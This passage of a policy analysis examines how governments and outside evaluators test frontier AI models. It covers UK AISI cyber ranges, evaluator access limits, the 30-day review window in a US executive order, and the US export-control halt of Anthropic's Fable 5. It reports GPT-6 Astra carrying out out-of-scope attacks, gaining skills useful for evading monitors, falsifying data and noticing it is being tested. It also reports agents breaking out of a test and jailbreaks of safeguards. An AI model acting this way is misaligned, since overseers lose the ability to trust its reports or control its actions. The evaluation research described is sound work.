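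The institute discusses its results with the developer before the public sees them. OpenAI could therefore include the British findings in its system card, with the caveat that the test is much weaker evidence about Astra's behaviour in the real world if the model attacks outside targets only when it correctly works out that they are simulated. The card adds that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when Astra came out.

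Finally, each side decides what to publish. OpenAI wrote in its launch summary that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In UK AISI's tests, published 25 days later, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both can be true, because the tests covered different work. OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, while UK AISI studied one kind of security work with the filters off. Still, a security firm that read only OpenAI's summary would have got the wrong impression of how Astra might behave in security work. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to run tests and publish the results.

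### Results from simulated attacks

UK AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

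OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May the website Tech Jack Solutions reported higher figures, 6 of 10 for Mythos and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but could not check them against UK AISI's own publication. The site also reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in about 3 of 10 attempts.

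Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models or to prove that Mythos improved between April and May. A model with a 50% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would complete three or fewer out of ten about one time in six. The more reliable finding is that these models sometimes completed an attack that earlier models never had.

The Last Ones is a small network with weak defences, so UK AISI built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6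 Sol failed every time. Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. UK AISI had expected to use the test for several months.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limits on this result. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching the network, and the network's software lacked the most recent security updates. Because of a set-up mistake, both models also started further inside the network than the evaluators had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that organisations should not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network. The test shows what the models can do when nobody responds to the attack. Defenders need to know more than this, but they could learn far less from the public version of the model.

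UK AISI also tests models' safeguards. In December 2025 it published a review of two years of its work, which the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers had found a way round the protections of every system they tried. But between one generation of models and the next, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

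### What evaluators lose with shallower access

Charnock and colleagues make a general case for deeper access, and the Astra system card adds some practical examples of what outsiders could not do because they lacked time or information.

UK AISI found that Astra had become much better at the skills a model would need to escape monitoring. Without writing down any reasoning, it could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also obeyed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48%. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it could not establish whether the model evades monitors. It made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

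The evaluators also lacked some of the summaries of Astra's reasoning, because the programming interface failed to supply up to 80% of them on long simulated attacks. Without these summaries, an evaluator can still see what the model did but has much less evidence of why, so a mistake can look like a deliberate violation.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But 41% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, and just over half at the maximum setting, included a remark that somebody might be testing it. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness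 of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

Deeper access seems to help. In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. This helped the center's team understand how the system was built before they attacked the finished product. OpenAI also shared non-public design details and tools. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's account, the red-teaming was more thorough than public materials would have allowed.

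Developers have serious reasons to limit what they share. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test. OpenAI then encrypted its saved copies of Astra and tightened access even for its own staff. A company that has just restricted its employees' access will be wary of giving outsiders access to the same model, and UK AISI's accident that month must have made companies more cautious. OpenAI also publishes only a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards because the full version could help attackers, though it has shown some of its biological threat scenarios to selected third parties.

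Trade secrets are the other concern. A rival could use Astra's raw reasoning to train its own model, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that reasoning to as few people as possible. But this is a better argument for precautions like those Charnock and colleagues propose than for giving evaluators nothing. Neither security nor secrecy explains why Apollo had only three days. A longer test would have delayed the release or required an earlier start, but would not by itself have revealed anything new about how OpenAI builds its models.

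### Whether the findings change anything

The clearest case of a government test leading to a fix came after release, when CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its team first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that its work with the two institutes led to "real-world security improvements" and describes rapid feedback to resolve the vulnerabilities. This is OpenAI's own account.

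There is no documented case of a government institute's findings delaying or stopping a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with UK AISI's warnings printed in its system card. When the institute published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the testers had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards, with extra vetting for customers who want wider access. In this reply, as relayed by TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI does not attribute the safeguards to anything UK AISI found. Confidential tests may well have led to changes, but the public cannot check this as long as the companies and institutes keep those changes secret.

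The December findings had a more visible effect on potential victims of attacks. The NCSC told British organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and take offline any old systems they cannot protect. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks.

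## How much time does a review need, and how much do governments get?

No public rule set the three days Apollo got with GPT-6 Astra, and CAISI has not disclosed whether its agreements set any time period. In June 2026, the US government did specify a period in one of its requests. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 describes access to certain models for up to 30 days, but much of the press misreported when those 30 days run.

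### What the order asks for

Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things, one of which is a classified benchmarking process. It measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to see its own result.

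The other is the voluntary framework that lets developers offer officials access to a covered model. The order sets conditions on insider risk, intellectual property and how officials may use the model.

Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful in making a biological virus would fall outside it, and officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test the model.

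The section's final clause rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that decline to take part may still be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

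The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials were still testing on day 40, a developer could not use the order to make them stop. On paper, the developer could go ahead with its release.

### Thirty days before what?

Trump's AI executive order counts the 30-day period for government access back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service and Levi and colleagues describe this correctly, and the latter add that the order envisages a narrow release to partners after the government's access period, not an immediate public launch. Some news reports counted back from public release instead. Fortune (2026) reported that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release", and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier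 version of AI executive order* (2026) described 30 days of "pre-public access". WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* made the same mistake.

The government therefore gets a covered model first, for up to 30 days, and then the partners get it for a period the order does not limit, before it is released to the public. A developer could give the government only five days, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum.

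OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like the second stage while the agencies were still writing the framework. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI opened a limited preview for trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government may have tested the model during those 12 days of restricted sale, but the dates don't show how much testing it did.

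A hospital that plans to buy a model one month after the government first sees it may have to wait longer, because the partners' stage adds to that time. The partners' stage also matters for defence. According to WIRED, the window is meant to give officials time to find and deal with vulnerabilities. A capable model may find a flaw in widely used software within a few hours, but the software's owners then have to write, test and install a repair. Much of that work would have to happen during the partners' stage.

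### How 90 days became 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft, which has the same clause about trusted partners but with "up to 90 days". Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

Politico reported that several technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the president's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had objected to the order and that OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). As Gizmodo summarises the reports, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Some in the industry wanted the period cut to 14 days, according to a client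 memo by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

WIRED's sources say that Trump approved the order on June 1 because he felt a 30-day window had enough industry support. He signed it the next day. BGR found only one other notable change from the draft, a larger role for the commerce secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had managed to delay the order but ultimately lost, because Trump signed practically the same document.

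Thirty days was also close to what some opponents of regulation had already accepted. In May, the James Madison Institute, which warned that a regulatory "choke point" would become a tool of political power, cited with approval an idea from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. They suggested that companies share a model with CAISI "a few weeks" before public release if it has materially new capabilities.

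The arguments in these accounts are about burden, China and precedent, and none is based on how long an evaluation takes. The number 30 reflects what the companies would tolerate. It could still turn out to be enough time, but nobody seems to have chosen it for that reason.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House chose to keep it from the public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

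The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to a second report by CBS News (2026), or on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework appears to have stayed secret into December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers the deadlines that officials and companies set for the Accord but does not mention the framework.

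The framework may not stay secret much longer. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans to investigate AI companies and the administration's ties to industry.

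More than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates Public Citizen, asked the president in September to publish the framework. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led with the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argue that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) makes the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Gold reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

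A company that knows roughly where the threshold lies can tell early whether its next model will cross it, leave a month free in its schedule and have staff with security clearances ready. A smaller rival may not find out until it has announced its launch date. For now, few small companies are likely to build a model that the NSA would consider dangerous, so the damage to competition is probably limited, but it will grow as the necessary skills and computing power become cheaper.

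There are good reasons to keep part of the framework classified. The NSA, like the builders of the chemistry test DualChem, has reason to hide its test questions because models could otherwise learn the answers. A company that knew the exact passing mark could also aim just below it. A precise list of the attacks that worry the NSA would show foreign intelligence services where the agency thinks American networks are weak. The coalition concedes in its letter that officials may need to withhold some portions.

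*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a sensible compromise in which officials publish a simple test of whether a model needs review but keep the detailed benchmark classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, and secret methods of assessment. One possible test is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier US rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that this can only be a first filter, because additional training that uses little computation can make a model far more capable without taking it over the threshold.

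None of the arguments for secrecy applies to the timetable. An attacker gains nothing from knowing whether the review period starts when a company signs a form or when officials first log in. De Mooy points out that the order does not define when the review starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. The framework may define all three, but only the companies that have read it can plan accordingly.

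### How much testing fits into a window

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on September 1. Officials need three days to set up accounts, connect their tools and check that everything works. Because the developer keeps improving the model, officials also need four days near the end to retest the final version. They spend the last three days writing their findings and discussing them with the company. These ten days are assumptions, and rather optimistic ones, since they leave no time for weekends or broken equipment. The remaining days are available for the main tests.

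| Window | Access begins | Main testing | Days of main testing | Days left if the other steps take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | August 18 | August 21 to 24 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 days | August 2 | August 5 to 24 | 20 | 10 |
| 90 days | June 3 | June 6 to August 24 | 80 | 70 |

The other steps take about as long in any window, so shortening the window reduces only the time for testing. Going from 30 days to 14 roughly halves the window but removes four-fifths of the main testing. If the other steps take 20 days, the 14-day window closes before the main tests can begin.

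In one of UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the median run took 42.6 hours. Evaluators with enough computing power can start dozens of runs at once, so they can collect a reasonable number of results in four days. But they often need to run a test, look at what went wrong and run it again. At that length, four days allow two rounds, 20 days allow 11, and 80 days allow 45. Evaluators tend to notice errors like UK AISI's set-up mistake in its hardest cyber range only after a first round.

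The calendar also works only if the officials have nothing else to do. If three companies submit models in the same month to a team that can handle one at a time, each gets fewer than seven of the 20 days. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff to finish on time. De Mooy wants a similar default, under which a company could release its model after a fixed period unless the government invoked a specific legal power. That protects companies from an open-ended review, but CAISI has a small budget and could miss many deadlines. A fair rule would at least start the review period on the day the officials' access works.

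### How long evaluators have had

There is little published evidence on how long evaluators get for testing, but it suggests that some have had less time than even the shortest proposal would give them. Apollo had three days with Astra, slightly less than the main testing period in the 14-day calendar, and UK AISI did not have time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. UK AISI had no time with Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release in 2025.

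These cases don't show what is typical. CAISI has not disclosed how long its evaluations took, and some may have lasted for months. Evaluators also have more reason to mention time when they ran short of it. The cases also don't show how much time would have been enough, because neither Apollo nor UK AISI gave a figure in its account of the Astra tests.

De Mooy mentions the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 and the 19 days for which an export-control order kept Anthropic's frontier models offline as examples of government discretion, but neither was a testing period.

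Evaluations probably need more time as models improve. When a model could work on a task for only a few minutes before getting stuck, an evaluator could run the test hundreds of times in an afternoon. Now that models can keep going for days, the tests can take days too. Better safeguards also lengthen evaluations because they take longer to break, as UK AISI found between two generations of models. One possible gap in the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the review may be too short to identify the risks. If the review were fixed at 30 days, that gap would widen with each generation of models.

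### When the model changes during the review

Officials who start reviewing early usually test a model that differs slightly from the one the public will get. OpenAI pointed this out about GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens if the model changes after officials have seen it.

Restarting the review period after every change would give a developer a reason not to fix a weakness it found in its filters a week before launch. But if changes never restarted it, a developer could submit an early, weaker version for review and then release a much more capable one.

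It makes more sense to match the retesting to the change. A new filter on the finished product calls for new attacks on the safeguards, but it doesn't change the model's underlying abilities. Further training can alter almost anything, so officials should repeat at least a sample of every test. Changes outside the model can matter just as much. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) points out in a May letter that today's systems get their abilities from the model, the computing power available to it and its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The group therefore wants the government to review developers instead of individual models. That would make it easier to follow changes over time, although officials would still have to decide which version to test.

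Four days of retesting can catch a large change but not a subtle one. Astra carried out forbidden attacks in about 29% of runs in UK AISI's simulation. If the final version of another model had started doing so at the same rate, ten runs would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one attack. But if a change had doubled the rate from 6% to 12%, evaluators would need roughly 350 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They can save much of that effort if the developer tells them exactly what it changed.

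### The cost of waiting

The longer a review takes, the more sales the developer loses, and the longer its customers, including those who would use the model to defend their networks, must rely on an older one. Competitors that did not volunteer for review, or that are based abroad, are not delayed. The 90-day proposal also fitted badly with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so to give officials the full 90 days, it would have had to hand over the later model about two weeks before releasing the earlier one.

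The value of another week of testing depends on the chance of finding a serious flaw and on how much more harm the developer can prevent by fixing it before release rather than after. Suppose that a week's delay costs $50 million in total, and that a week of tests has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that the developer would then fix. The delay is worth its cost if the early fix prevents more than $2.5 billion in damage. A flaw that lets users get rude jokes out of a chatbot would clearly not cause that much damage, but one that lets criminals shut down hospitals easily could. If the developer would release the model regardless of the result, the extra week has almost no value as a safety measure.

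Testing after release can replace some of the review time before it if the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, close a security hole or withdraw the model within hours. CAISI found flaws of this fixable kind in ChatGPT Agent after its release. Another week of secret testing might have found them sooner, but OpenAI could still repair the product for everyone at once. To test after release, officials need continued access, including to versions without safeguards. CAISI's 2024 agreements provided for access after release, but section 3 of the order mentions only the period before.

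Testing a model after release is a poor substitute for testing it beforehand when the harm is quick or permanent. A developer cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once a user has copied them, or undo a break-in at a power company.

The stage when only partners have access can provide some of the missing time. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have early access, which is few enough for a developer to watch closely and cut off if necessary. Officials could keep testing while those organisations used the model, and a public launch would wait for the results. The order allows this arrangement, which would let a developer start earning money from the model after at most 30 days. But someone should tell the partners that they would be taking a risk by using a model whose review was unfinished.

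This arrangement doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't fix or recall the copies, so any testing that could change the release has to happen first. Developers of open models most need to know how long a review will take, but the White House has mostly left them out of the discussion.

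## What happens when a government wants more than a company has offered?

A review window is useful only once a company and a government have agreed on a review. Between April and July 2026, the European Commission repeatedly asked Anthropic for a model that the company had given to others, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models it had released. The two disputes overlapped in June because the US order also blocked the access that the Europeans had nearly secured.

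### Europe asks for Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish UK AISI's simulated attack on a company. Anthropic kept it from the public because hackers might exploit it, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial companies. Anthropic then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. UK AISI also had the model, but no EU body did.

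By April 17, Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission. Mobile World Live (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". That gave the Commission grounds to ask how Anthropic was handling the risk, but a duty to assess risk does not by itself require a company to hand over its model.

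Anthropic also had to consider the White House, where officials said in late April that they opposed expanding Glasswing by about 70 organisations, to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives their reasons as security and a shortage of computing capacity. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with the government. A month later, an unnamed source in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* thought that access for the EU would probably need American approval too. No known legal rule required such approval in May, so the government's consent was a political matter.

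OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission a cyber model of its own. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, made the offer by letter in the second week of May. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, says the model was a cyber version of GPT-5.5 and the plan included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. GPT-5.5 had performed almost as well as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's simulated attack, so the offer was valuable. It also made Anthropic look unhelpful. The week before, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

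Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have trusted the British and not the EU because it wanted only the best outside testers, with the least risk of leaks and the least bureaucracy. UK AISI had a track record, he said, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Some of the AI Office's own officials reportedly considered it understaffed.

Experts disagreed about how much Europe was losing. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, worried about banks that rely on ageing software and could not test it against the new model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less capable models. Europe probably also benefited indirectly, since its companies run much of the American software that the Glasswing partners were repairing.

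In the last days of May, after Commission officials had arranged to visit San Francisco, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA is a security agency and does not enforce the AI Act, which may have made it an easier choice than the AI Office. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for using the model securely before ENISA could have access. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, a Lithuanian news report, mentions an open question about what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model.

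### Four days in June

On June 9, with those terms still unsettled, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the abilities Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. The company says it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private firms. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

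Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

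Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get Mythos. The Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off one global telecommunications firm when officials asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in some reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have set off a decision that some officials already wanted.

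The two sides give different accounts of how long Anthropic had to respond. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Reuters, describes about 24 hours of effort involving Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Both accounts could be accurate if the company had most of a day to argue about the jailbreak and then 90 minutes to comply.

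Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

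### Was the jailbreak serious?

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, presented the government's case on X the next day. He wrote that the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the administration then acted "reluctantly". Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that a prompt fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

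Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration the company saw, in which the technique revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models altogether.

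The evidence published since then mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. UK AISI had found a way round the protections of every system it had tried, so flawless protection was never a realistic standard.

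The government's side is harder to check without its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own specialists had a high opinion of the original safeguards, which the government had treated as broken.

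The administration did have reason to worry about Mythos itself. In June, American security agencies said the model had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours (Euronews, 2026). Anyone who had just learned this would want a quick answer about even a small hole in the safeguards. It was reasonable to ask Anthropic to close the hole, and the company did so within 18 days. But ninety minutes, though long enough to switch a model off, was hardly enough to find out whether that was necessary.

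### Can answering a question be an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it doesn't need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of semiconductors to particular buyers in China. This letter was broader than any before it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

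Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One regulates exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it fits badly with an order that also covered Canadians and Danes. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the order better. But both provisions apply only if something is exported.

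Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights probably receives such technology. An ordinary user gets the model's answers through an online service but never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

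The department's best reply is that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train a copy of the model on them, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that a skilled engineer can similarly work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

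Legal scholars disagree. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the framework plausible on its face because some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He is more doubtful about banning all foreign use, which the government would have to justify by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

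A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, while Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. A developer whose best products are offline benefits more from a deal in two weeks than from a strong legal argument that might succeed in a year.

### How the models came back

The order affected Europe immediately. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected on practical grounds to sorting users by nationality, because the order did not cover an American cybercriminal but cut off a French or British specialist protecting critical infrastructure.

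The order stalled ENISA's invitation, because Anthropic could no longer give the agency the model without a licence, whatever the two agreed. ENISA's representatives were due to meet Anthropic on June 18, as arranged before the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had taken the matter to the White House by June 25.

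On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their daily talks had made "significant progress". His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the American organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. The controls remained in place for everyone else, and the public still had no access to Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

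The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconveniences customers too.

Anthropic published commitments to the US government with the announcement. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, and assign technical staff to help them. It will quickly notify the government about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised computing power for government tests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed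 to proactively detect and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

Foreign governments got no comparable promises. On July 1, the day Fable came back, the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and said it would intensify its talks with the company, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports. Six days later, Euronews wrote that ENISA already had restricted access through Glasswing, but this was almost certainly a mistake, because the Commission did not announce access until September.

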